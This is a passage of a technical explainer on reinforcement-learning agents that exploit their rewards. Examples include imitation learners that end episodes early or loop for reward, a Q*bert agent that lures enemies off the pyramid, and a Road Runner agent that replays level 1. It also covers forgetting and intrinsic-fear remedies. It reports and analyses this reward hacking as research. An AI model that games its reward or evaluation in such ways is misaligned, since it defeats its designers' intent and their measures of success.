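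With log D as the reward, even a perfect imitator loses 0.69 per step, or 693 over a walk of 1,000 steps without discounting. A robot that falls over after ten steps loses only about 46, even if D is as low as 0.01 at every step. Falling can therefore be the better policy under this reward, even for an agent that can walk.

The third formula can take either sign, but early in training it is usually negative, because the classifier easily tells a beginner from an expert and D is low for nearly everything the agent does. With D = 0.1, each step earns about −2.2, so an episode of 100 steps earns −220 and one of 5 steps earns −11. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish the episode early at this stage instead of imitating the expert. Imitation would earn more, since 100 steps at D = 0.9 earn +220, but an agent that cannot yet do what the expert does can get stuck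 ending episodes early, just as the novice can get stuck choosing the pit in the corridor with the prize of 100.

Unlike the reward in the corridor, this reward changes during training because the program retrains the classifier after every batch of episodes. The best policy under the reward can therefore change too, and nobody can work it out in advance from the formula alone.

### Looping for reward

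Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the middle to the start. If it does this once before finishing, it makes four moves.

Two of those four moves go from start to middle, and so does one of the expert's two. The proportions are equal, so an ideal classifier outputs D = 1/2 for that move. The final move makes up a quarter of the agent's moves and half of the expert's, which gives D = 2/3. The step back never appears in the recordings, so D = 0. Under −log(1 − D) these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and with γ = 0.99 the returns are

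direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44.

The agent scores higher than the expert it is supposed to copy. The direct route would beat looping only if the final move earned about 50 times as much as the first, or 34.5. Retraining the classifier raises the final move's reward, because that move becomes rarer in the agent's data the more the agent loops. But with n loops per episode, the reward is only log(n + 2), which is 4.6 for 100 loops.

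The result holds whatever the details of the classifier. Jena and colleagues assume one that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and zero for any other, and calculate that looping earns a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. Most training uses a γ much closer to 1.

### A learned reward for the state after the end

All these biases come from paying zero after the end. The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, or DAC, is to let the classifier set that reward too. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, the program adds an artificial "absorbing" state that repeats forever. It does the same to the expert's recordings. The state has an extra input set to 1, which marks it as the end, and all its other inputs are 0. The classifier then learns whether being finished is typical of the expert, and the return from the last real step becomes

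r(last step) + γ r(end)/(1 − γ).

In the earlier example, the agent had D = 0.1. Under the third formula, with γ = 0.99 and D also 0.1 for the end state, that agent earns −220 in total if it lives forever. If it dies after five steps, it earns about −11 for those steps and about −209 for being dead. The total is the same, so the agent no longer gains anything by dying. If the expert never falls, its recordings contain no end states, so D for the end state drops further and dying becomes worse than living. In a task with a goal, the expert always finishes and an agent that delays seldom does, so D for the end state rises and finishing becomes better than delaying.

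Kostrikov and colleagues first showed how much the sign of the reward alone can raise an agent's score. They trained a one-legged hopping robot with the reward −log(1 − D) but left the classifier untrained, so that it output 0.5 for every pair. The robot received 0.69 per step whatever it did, and no information from the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate.

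They then tested tasks in which survival bias hurts. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the end state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the remedy was added. Agents trained with the third formula also needed the remedy, to stop them from ending episodes early.

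### When there are several ways to end

The program blanks out every other input, so one artificial state stands for every kind of ending. Jena and colleagues object that the classifier then cannot tell a good ending from a bad one. Suppose an expert always opens a red door, which ends the episode, but opening any other door ends it too. If D is 0.6 for the end state, the third formula gives a reward of 0.41 per step forever, which adds up to about 40 with γ = 0.99. If D is 0.01 for opening the wrong door, an agent that opens it loses 4.6 on that step and then collects the 40. The right door still gives a higher return, but only by a few points, and a clumsy agent may lose those points on the way to it.

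They tested this in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, the agent can reach the goal or step into lava. The expert was a trained program that supplied 1,000 recordings of about ten steps each. The table gives the share of episodes in which the finished agent completed the task.

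| | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random, which fits the objection. The other results are harder to interpret. Jena and colleagues wrote their own on-policy version of DAC, whereas the original is off-policy. Their version also fell short in DoorKey, where episodes can end in only one way, so something besides multiple endings hurt its performance there. Each figure comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the gap between 93% and 97% in GoToDoor is about two episodes.

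Jena and colleagues recommend the third formula, which they call a "neutral" reward, without any special treatment of endings. Their argument assumes a classifier that gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops then gets alternating rewards that roughly cancel, and one that ends the episode early gets −R where the expert would get +R, so following the expert is best. The argument is about the best policy and compares the expert with an agent that can already follow it up to the last step. An agent early in training that gets −R on nearly every step still does better by ending the episode.

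Later experiments suggest that this gap matters. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained agents on six standard control tasks with eight reward formulas and scaled the scores so that an expert gets about 1. With five demonstrations and the policy-gradient method PPO, the neutral reward scored almost exactly 0 on the hopper and a two-legged walker, and 0.014 on a four-legged robot. The always-positive −log(1 − D) scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on all three. The two formulas did equally well on a running robot and a reaching arm, where episodes have a fixed length. Since the formulas differ mainly in how they treat endings, termination bias probably explains the neutral reward's low scores on the other three tasks.

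Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. That may only reflect the choice of tasks, since most of the six reward a robot for staying on its feet. More positive rewards did not always work better, either. A formula that gave a reward of at least 1 on every step, however poor the imitation, reached only 0.56 on the hopper and 0.24 on the walker. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. On another two-legged walker, the neutral reward worked well with TD3 but poorly with PPO.

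More recent work still adjusts the sign by hand. Kim, Bae and colleagues (*RAPID*, 2025) trained a drone to fly fast among trees, in episodes that ended at the goal or in a collision. They started from a method that assigns the end state a reward of +2 in the expert's data and −2 in the learner's. The +2 made training unstable because the drone could get high rewards at an ending even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, so they lowered it to 0. In the densest test forest, their drone flew an average of 40 metres towards a goal 60 metres away, compared with 19 metres for the original method.

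Kim and colleagues had also changed how the program calculates the value of the end state, so the lower reward may not account for the whole gain. They calculated it directly as r/(1 − γ) and found this more stable than updating an estimate step by step. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the opposite. The results may differ because DAC's reward for the end state shifts as the classifier learns, and with γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies every shift by about 100, whereas Kim and colleagues used fixed rewards.

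*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robot-arm agents that never complete the task because they collect a positive learned reward for as long as the episode continues. Its remedy is to cap the reward and subtract the cap, so that every step gives a negative reward. This works when success is the only way to end an episode. If dropping the object also ended it, the agent would have a reason to drop the object.

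### Two tests that differ only in sign

An algorithm with either bias looks excellent on a task that suits it. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tests, adapted from the three-state example, that expose the bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave from the second state to a terminal one. Every step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert stays, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert leaves at the first opportunity. The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations, not these rewards.

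Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of Ho and Ermon's method 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. All three go by the same name, and a researcher who ran only one of the tests could have concluded that any of them was perfect or useless, depending on the test.

On both tests, another algorithm did as well as the expert in some runs and no better than random in others. It learns a reward from preferences, using pairs of short clips of behaviour labelled to show which is better. The version tested compared clips of equal length and ignored the ends of episodes. Every step in these tasks is worth the same, so all clips of a given length tie. The algorithm therefore learned nothing and kept its random initial reward, and its results depended on whether that reward happened to be positive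 or negative.

### Preferences leave the constant open

The same difficulty affects preference learning more generally. The usual model says that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in each clip. If both clips have n steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds cn to both sums, and the difference stays the same. The labels therefore cannot determine c, although c can decide whether the trained agent wants its episodes to end.

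Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied what happens next. They argue that people do not really add up rewards when they compare clips, but judge how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. In that case the program learns something other than a reward, the *optimal advantage*

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

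Here Q* is the return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and V* is the return from behaving optimally from the start. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The optimal policy stays optimal when the exact advantage is used as the reward, because it earns 0 and no policy can earn more.

A learned advantage contains errors. Suppose that in the corridor the best actions get +0.01 instead of 0, and a step back also gets +0.01. Walking directly to the goal then earns 0.5 over fifty steps, while pacing back and forth for 200 steps earns 2. Without a step limit or discounting, pacing earns an unlimited amount. If the same actions get −0.01 instead, pacing forever accumulates an unlimited penalty, so any ending the agent can reach is better. Knox and colleagues state the rule in terms of loops, which are stretches of behaviour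 that begin and end in the same state. The agent avoids ending the episode if the best loop has a positive total and seeks to end it if every loop has a negative total, though discounting weakens the effect.

To test the rule, they compared two agents that used the learned function differently. One took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, a choice that adding a constant to the function cannot change. The other treated the function as a reward and maximised the total. They made 1,080 comparisons across 90 small grid worlds, with computer-generated preferences. The two agents performed differently in 75 comparisons, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. The differences in the other two were small. In the remaining 93% of comparisons, mistaking the function for a reward made no difference to performance.

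Knox and colleagues use a remedy similar to DAC's. They let clips run past the end of an episode into a state that repeats with a reward of 0, which gives the labels some information about the constant. In 30 grid worlds, this brought the learned value of the best action closer to 0, though not all the way. It greatly affected the agent that treated the learned function as a reward, but had no noticeable effect on the other agent. They warn that even with this change, an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

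Knox and colleagues note that the usual way of training chatbots from preferences avoids the accumulation, because it treats each reply as a separate decision and ignores what comes later in the conversation. They suspect that this problem is part of the reason researchers working on other tasks commonly force every episode to run for the same length, since the constant then doesn't matter.

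## Atari agents that die on purpose for points

In the corridor, the pendulum and the imitation tasks, agents died to escape penalties, because death ended the episode. Many video games give the player several lives, so play continues after a death and dying can earn points. Researchers usually train agents on such games through the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen and chooses joystick movements. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that its reward is, by convention, the game's own score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) warns that in some games an agent can maximise this score by looping through small rewards, as in the boat race.

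### Luring an enemy off the edge in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network with about 1.7 million parameters to play it. They used an evolution strategy, a type of method from the 1970s that improves a policy by trial and selection. Each round had three steps:

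1. The program made 798 copies of the network and changed the parameters of each copy slightly at random.
2. Each copy played one game, and the program recorded its final score.
3. The program moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50 copies, in which the highest scorers counted most.

Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors. A game could last up to 25,000 steps, and losing a life did not end it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose this rule so that the method could learn strategies spanning several lives.

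One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another, so it kept repeating the cycle.

Suppose a game awards an extra life for every E points, and the enemy is worth p points. Each death then buys back p/E of a life, so an agent with L lives can die roughly

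L / (1 − p/E)

times. If the enemy is worth half a life, three lives allow six deaths, and if it is worth nine tenths of a life, they allow thirty. Once p reaches E the lives never run out, and only the step limit stops the agent. Because the evolution strategy ranks the copies by final score alone, a death lowers a copy's rank only if it costs points later, and here it costs none.

The size of the rewards probably mattered too. Many Atari agents learn from *clipped* rewards, which keep only the sign, so a large reward counts the same as a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they noticed their agents concentrated on high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. With clipping, killing the enemy would have earned the same reward as changing the colour of one cube.

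It is unclear how often training finds this loop, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how many of their three Q*bert runs at the main setting learned to bait the enemy. The three final policies averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. The highest average came from a different exploit, a bug in the game. After completing the first level, the agent hopped about apparently at random, the platforms began to blink, and its score climbed to nearly a million before the step limit. This worked in only 8 of the 30 test games, but that was enough to produce the high average. Since Chrabaszcz and colleagues credit the bug with their unprecedented scores, the loop of deaths was probably a local optimum, even under the reward as written.

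Some of their other agents died early without gaining anything from it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, in most runs the agent settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. It occasionally hit an enemy, which was enough to beat a random policy by a wide margin, but it never learned to detect low oxygen.

### Replaying the first level of Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased along a desert road by a coyote. According to *OCAtari* (2023), the game starts with three lives and awards points for eating seeds and steel shot and for destroying the coyote. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, list it among eight games in which simple random exploration finds a *score exploit*, a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Hester, Vecerik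 and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, report that agents typically reach superhuman scores on Road Runner with such an exploit, which looks very different from human play.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gets itself killed at a precise moment on level 1, after which the game makes it repeat part of that level. It scores more points there than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

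An invented example shows why this is hard to unlearn. Suppose level 1 is worth 5,000 points, and dying just before the end sends the agent back to replay a stretch worth 4,000. The agent has three lives and ignores how many are left. If it dies on level 1 every time, it earns 5,000 + 4,000 + 4,000 = 13,000. If it goes on to level 2 instead, it needs more than 8,000 points there with its three lives to do better.

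| Skill on level 2 | Points per life on level 2 | Always dies on level 1 | Always goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 500 | 13,000 | 6,500 |
| Improving | 2,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| Expert | 6,000 | 13,000 | 23,000 |

Going on to level 2 becomes the better policy only when the agent can earn about 2,670 points per life there, more than five times what the novice earns. An agent that always dies on level 1 gets no practice at level 2. If it goes on by chance one time in twenty, it reaches level 2 in about one game in seven, and its average score falls from 13,000 to about 12,560. As in the corridor, training therefore makes these visits rarer. An agent that kept count of its lives could save the last one for level 2, which would raise its score to 13,500 and give it a little practice.

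Discounting can strengthen the trap. An agent that loses a life loses play at the end of the game. With γ = 0.99, the value that both Saunders and Hester used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its size. If the end of the game is that far off, losing a life barely lowers the agent's discounted return, whereas the seeds on the replayed stretch are only a few steps away and keep most of their value.

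Researchers disagree about whether the real exploit is a trap. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum that would never trap a human player, while Bellemare and colleagues describe behaviour of this kind as optimal by the measure that Atari researchers use. Their best Road Runner agent averaged about 50,600 points, whereas *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports an average of 447,833. The later result does not settle the disagreement, because an agent could raise its total score either by getting further into the game or by becoming better at replaying the first level.

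### Whether a lost life ends the episode

The training program can end an episode when the game is over or whenever the agent loses a life, and this choice largely determines whether the agent can learn to die on purpose for points. As with timeouts, it determines whether the agent's estimate for the fatal step includes the value of the play that follows.

Under the game-over rule, a novice with three lives at the end of level 1 can earn another 8,000 points by dying repeatedly, or 1,500 by going on to level 2. Under the lost-life rule, dying is worth 0 and going on is worth 500, so even a novice prefers to go on and gets the practice it needs. At first it scores only half as much per game as the replaying agent, so a researcher who compared the two early in training might conclude that the lost-life rule was a mistake.

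The deep Q-network, or DQN, was the first program to match human players on a large share of Atari games. Its developers used the lost-life rule in training but tested the agent on whole games. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls the rule essential to DQN's performance and reports that an agent trained with it did significantly better on Seaquest throughout training. The paper defends the rule partly by arguing that it is hard to imagine a situation in which losing a life would be optimal. A few months later, Chrabaszcz and colleagues published a policy that gained points by repeatedly losing lives.

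*Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that the lost-life rule makes an agent averse to risk, because it gives death a future value of 0. As with the pendulum, the effect depends on the sign of the reward. Hester and colleagues describe Pitfall as having frequent penalties and very few positive rewards, so the rule could make an early death attractive there. When several policies take turns to play, short episodes have a practical advantage, according to *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), because they keep any one policy from supplying most of the data for long stretches.

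The case for the game-over rule is that the game continues after a lost life. Treating a lost life as the end introduces the same kind of error as recording a timeout as a death. The agent never learns what a life is worth, because its estimates leave out everything that happens after it loses one. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) warns that an agent whose game ends at the first death may learn only to survive, without collecting rewards. To avoid cutting off the later parts of the game, some programs mark the death as an end in the agent's data but let the game continue. The next "episode" then depends on the previous one. In Breakout, for example, an agent that played well with its first life starts its second with fewer bricks left to hit.

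Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game ends. They concede that this often makes it hard for an agent to learn that losing a life matters, but they want agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible and doubt that the lives signal is useful. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a Google research framework, follows their advice by default, although the lost-life rule improved performance in some of the simpler games in its own tests.

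The largest measured drop in score from the lost-life rule was in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms in which rewards are rare. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent on it for 200 million frames, in a version of the emulator that repeats the agent's previous action at random times. The agent averaged 1,127 points under the game-over rule and 143 under the lost-life rule. They call this evidence anecdotal. Without the random repeats, they report the same score under both rules, 273.70 points, a coincidence that makes the comparison harder to trust.

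In these results, neither rule works better for every game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested both and concluded that the choice affects scores enough that results under one rule can't be compared with results under the other. A designer who wants an agent to finish Q*bert's levels can use the lost-life rule, which removes the reason to bait the enemy as long as the points for the kill arrive after the program has recorded the death. If they arrive on the same step, the agent still receives them but no longer counts the value of the extra life they earn.

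A fixed penalty for dying, which helped in the corridor, would do little in the Road Runner example. Both policies lose all three lives, so the penalty lowers their scores equally if there is no discounting.

### Demonstrations, exploration bonuses and later starts

An agent could learn what lies beyond level 1 from recordings of human play. Hester and colleagues developed a method that first trains a Q-learner on such recordings alone. Besides making the usual updates, the method pushes the value of the human's action above those of all other actions, because the recordings contain no evidence about actions the human never took. The agent then plays the game itself and learns from both its own experience and the recordings, which stay in its replay memory permanently.

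They had only 5,574 recorded transitions for Road Runner, about six minutes of play and the smallest set for any of their 42 games. Even so, the agent scored higher than a similar one trained without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps. After that the two performed equally well, so the demonstrations apparently did not lead the agent to a better policy in the end.

The quality of the recordings may explain this. The best human game scored 20,200, less than agents without demonstrations can reach. A recording of mediocre play on level 2 can't make continuing look better than a profitable replay, just as the recorded walk in the corridor made no difference when the prize was 20. Hester and colleagues don't describe how their agent was playing by the end, so we don't know whether it adopted the exploit.

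*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* describes an agent that learned partly from demonstrations but still exploited a bug in a simulated stacking task. It learned to stack properly after the researchers fixed the bug.

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Bellemare and colleagues estimated how often the agent had already seen something like the current screen, a number they call a pseudo-count and write N̂, and added a reward of

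β / √(N̂ + 0.01).

With β = 0.01, the value used with the policy-gradient method A3C, the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for a completely new screen and about 0.001 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. It therefore soon gets almost no bonus for replaying level 1, but still gets one for its first visits to level 2.

On Road Runner, the bonus raised the average score from 36,934 to 49,030 in one version of the emulator and from 41,059 to 50,646 in another. On Q*bert, the gains were only about 5% and less than 1%. The agent may have improved on Road Runner by learning to play level 2 or by finding a higher-scoring way to replay level 1, and we can't tell which from the scores. The bonus also fades as level 2 becomes familiar. In the invented example, the bonus would have to keep the agent going back to level 2 until the agent could score about 2,670 points per life, or the agent would return to dying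 on level 1.

Starting some games on level 2 lets the agent practice that level. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes commands that save and restore the complete state of a game, so a program can begin an episode anywhere that a person or another agent has reached. In the example, an agent that starts on level 2 cannot return to level 1, so everything it earns depends on how well it plays from there. Once it earns more than 2,670 points per life, going on to level 2 becomes the better choice in a normal game too. The agent still needs some normal games to learn to connect the end of level 1 with the rewards that follow.

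Hester and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, Human Checkpoint Replay, which started games from points that human players had reached. It outperformed mixing human recordings into the agent's replay memory, which did only slightly better than a random agent. But Hester and colleagues wanted a method for systems such as data centres, where there is often no accurate simulator and nobody can restore an earlier state at will.

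Starting episodes later in the game helps only if a better strategy is available there and the exploit is not. Road Runner meets both conditions because the agent is past level 1. In Q*bert, enemies also chase the player on later levels, so an agent that started there could probably keep luring them over the edge.

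## Agents that forget what killed them

The agents in the earlier cases died because dying brought more reward than surviving, or because they had not yet found anything better. An agent can also learn to avoid a fatal mistake and then, after a long time, make it again. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* by training deep Q-networks on simple tasks. The networks kept repeating old mistakes for as long as training continued.

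### A hill with a cliff at the top

In a task called Adventure Seeker, the agent stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Its position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A step moves it 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but an agent that goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when the agent is below some threshold position and left when it is above it.

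A standard network with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly found a policy close to this. With more training, it switched to moving right from every position and walked off the edge. It then alternated between the two policies. In every run, the number of deaths per step settled at a constant level despite further training.

Every reward here is positive and death is worth 0, so dying was not the best policy. The agent had already found a nearly optimal policy and then lost it, so it was not stuck in the way the novice in the corridor was.

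### How avoiding a danger removes the evidence for it

Lipton and colleagues explain the relapses by *catastrophic forgetting*, a network's loss of what it learned earlier when it trains on data that no longer contains it. The cycle runs as follows:

1. While the agent still dies often, its data contain many falls, and the network learns a low value for stepping right near the edge.
2. The agent acts on these values and stays away from the edge.
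3. New data now come almost entirely from safe positions. The replay memory discards the old falls to make room for them.
4. Each update changes weights that the network uses for every position, so its estimates near the edge drift, with no data from there to correct them.
5. Once stepping right looks better than stepping left near the edge, the agent falls again. The new deaths enter the data, and the cycle restarts.

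A lookup table breaks the cycle at the fourth step because it keeps a separate entry for each state and action. Suppose stepping right is worth 50 at position 0.5, 70 at 0.7, and 1 at the edge, where it leads to a fall. The table keeps that 1 however long the agent spends lower down, whereas a straight line fitted to the first two values gives 100 at the edge. What the agent sees on the safe part of the hill suggests that further right is always better, and Lipton and colleagues blame the shape of the reward for the collapse into always moving right. But a table is impractical when a task has too many states to list.

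The evidence quickly becomes scarce. For example, suppose the memory holds one million transitions and the program trains on a random batch of 32 after every step.

| | One death per 100 steps | One death per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the memory | 10,000 | 10 |
| Average deaths in a batch of 32 | 0.32 | 0.00032 |
| Batches for each death replayed | about 3 | 3,125 |

The program still replays each stored death about 32 times before discarding it, the same as any other transition, but thousands of updates about survival now separate one replayed death from the next. If the agent improves to one death in ten million steps, the memory contains no deaths about 90% of the time.

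A larger penalty for dying, which helped in the corridor, does not solve this. It makes each replayed death count for more, but Lipton and colleagues point out that it has no effect once the memory has discarded the fatal transitions.

Later evidence from a different task supports the link between forgetting and discarded data. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One agent used SAC, an off-policy method, with a memory of one million transitions. It kept parking well in the first kind of space until about step 1.25 million, when it had discarded roughly half of its data from that task. An agent using PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the skill soon after the first change of task.

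When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on it alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four skills. The researchers changed the data in this experiment, whereas in Adventure Seeker the data changed because the agent succeeded.

### A second network that predicts danger

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which adds a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever the agent dies, the program puts the last few states before death into a danger store and the earlier states of that episode into a safe store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*. After every step, the program trains the second network on a batch drawn half from each store, labeled 1 for danger and 0 for safety.

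The program never discards the danger states, which takes little memory because deaths are rare. A batch of 32 therefore always contains 16 of them, even if the agent has not died for a million steps.

The prediction F then lowers the target towards which the Q-network moves its estimate:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. (The published formula leaves out γ.) If the step is fatal, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a state with a predicted danger of 10% lowered the target by 4 points, while a step can earn at most about 1.

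The Q-network still trains on recent experience and can forget. But if its policy drifts uphill again, the agent enters the zone where F is high before it reaches the edge. The penalties there lower its value estimates for going further while it still has time to turn round.

The fear radius must therefore be long enough for the agent to escape. Five steps were enough on the hill, but not in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. With a short radius, some Cart-Pole runs went well and others badly. In the bad runs, the second network signaled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these milder warnings gave the agent more to learn from.

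Lengthening the radius to 20 made training unstable, because early episodes of Cart-Pole last fewer than 20 steps and every state in them therefore counted as dangerous. Raising λ gradually from zero to its full value over the first million steps solved this.

### Results on toy tasks and Atari games

On the two toy tasks, Lipton and colleagues counted any ending the agent should have avoided as a catastrophe. On the three Atari games they added in a later version, they counted every lost life as one.

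| Task | Catastrophe | Standard network | With intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | Kept dying at a constant rate | Stopped dying within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Pole falls or cart leaves the screen | Typically 4,000 to 5,000 deaths | A few hundred deaths in the good runs with a short radius |
| Seaquest | Lost life | Lower score | Higher score, similar death rate |
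| Asteroids | Lost life | Lower score | Higher score, fewer deaths |
| Freeway | Lost life | Scored nothing in a few thousand episodes | Learned to score |

The toy results are striking, but they do not show that better memory caused all of the improvement. In Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road, the standard network never scored, so it had no success to forget. Fear probably helped there by guiding exploration, and Lipton and colleagues credit reward shaping.

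They also tried a simpler remedy for forgetting, replaying fatal states more often, but it did no better than the standard network. This suggests that a shortage of deaths in the batches was not the whole problem. One possible reason is that replaying a fatal step corrects only the estimate for that step, and the correction reaches earlier steps only if the program replays those too. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), which proposes a compact replacement for a large replay memory, raises a similar concern about storing isolated transitions. Its method stores chains of connected transitions, with each transition skipping over several steps.

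In Seaquest, the agent scored more with intrinsic fear than without it but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy that trades lives for points, as the Q*bert agent did. A penalty for danger can't stop such a strategy if the points are worth more than the penalty.

### What the theory guarantees

The fear penalty does not have the potential-based form that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it could make a worse policy optimal. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best policy under the original reward is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Then the best policy under the penalised reward loses at most

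λε

in average reward per step. The proof is short. The original best policy would pay at most λε in fear penalties, so the best penalised policy must score at least that well after penalties. Removing its own penalties can only raise its score.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value used on the hill, the guarantee is useless once ε reaches 2.5%, because it then allows a loss of 1 per step, the most a policy could earn. The assumption that a good policy stays out of danger is also doubtful on the hill, because the reward keeps rising up to the edge. By a rough calculation with γ = 0.99, the best policy stays about 0.05 below the edge, five steps from a fall.

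A second theorem allows for errors in the danger classifier. If the agent plans with the true discount factor, then with probability at least 1 − δ these errors cost it no more than an amount of the order of

λ(V + log(1/δ))/N,

where N is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. More data therefore make the errors less costly. The constant in the proof is 3,200, however, so with λ = 40 and V = 100 the bound means little until N exceeds about 13 million.

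The theorem also assumes that the examples come from states the trained agent visits, but the two stores hold states from older policies, and the program draws from them in equal shares. An appendix adds a term for how much the visited states change between updates, but that change causes the forgetting. Neither theorem shows that a Q-network trained this way will stop dying, since both concern policies that are already optimal for the penalised reward.

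### The cost of labels and of too much fear

Intrinsic fear requires someone to define a catastrophe in terms the program can detect. In these tests, the game supplied the label automatically. Lipton and colleagues also imagine a robot barber that earns reward for a closer shave, which encourages it to press harder and at a steeper angle. Its designer would need a way to detect cuts, and the robot would have to cause some before the danger store contained anything.

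A classifier that gives false alarms everywhere can bring back the incentive to die. Suppose an agent on the hill earns 0.9 per step with γ = 0.99 and λ = 40. If F is correctly 0 in safe states, living is worth 90 and dying about −39. If F is 0.05 in every safe state, the fear penalty is 2 points per step and living forever is worth −110, so dying is better. Dying becomes the better choice once F in safe states exceeds about 0.03.

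Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, using Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where dying brings no penalty. An earlier method penalised the agent according to how closely its current view resembled a recorded danger. In practice it always penalised the agent, by about half a point per step. Episodes lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for an agent without a fear penalty. Sanchez and colleagues explain that the constant penalty in effect punished the agent for staying alive.

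Sanchez and colleagues' method compares short sequences of views with 38 recorded approaches to danger, so the agent doesn't have to die to learn what is dangerous. It penalises the agent only when the resemblance passes a threshold. They conclude that the agent is too timid to find the goal when the threshold is low, and takes more risks when it is high.

| Threshold for fear | Average episode length | Average task reward |
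|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The figures only partly support this. The agent with the middle threshold survived longest and found the goal least often, and none of the agents came close to solving the task. A method that relied on ready-made optimal policies earned 0.769. Longer survival therefore did not show that the agents had learned to do what the designers wanted.

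### Recent methods for keeping rare failures

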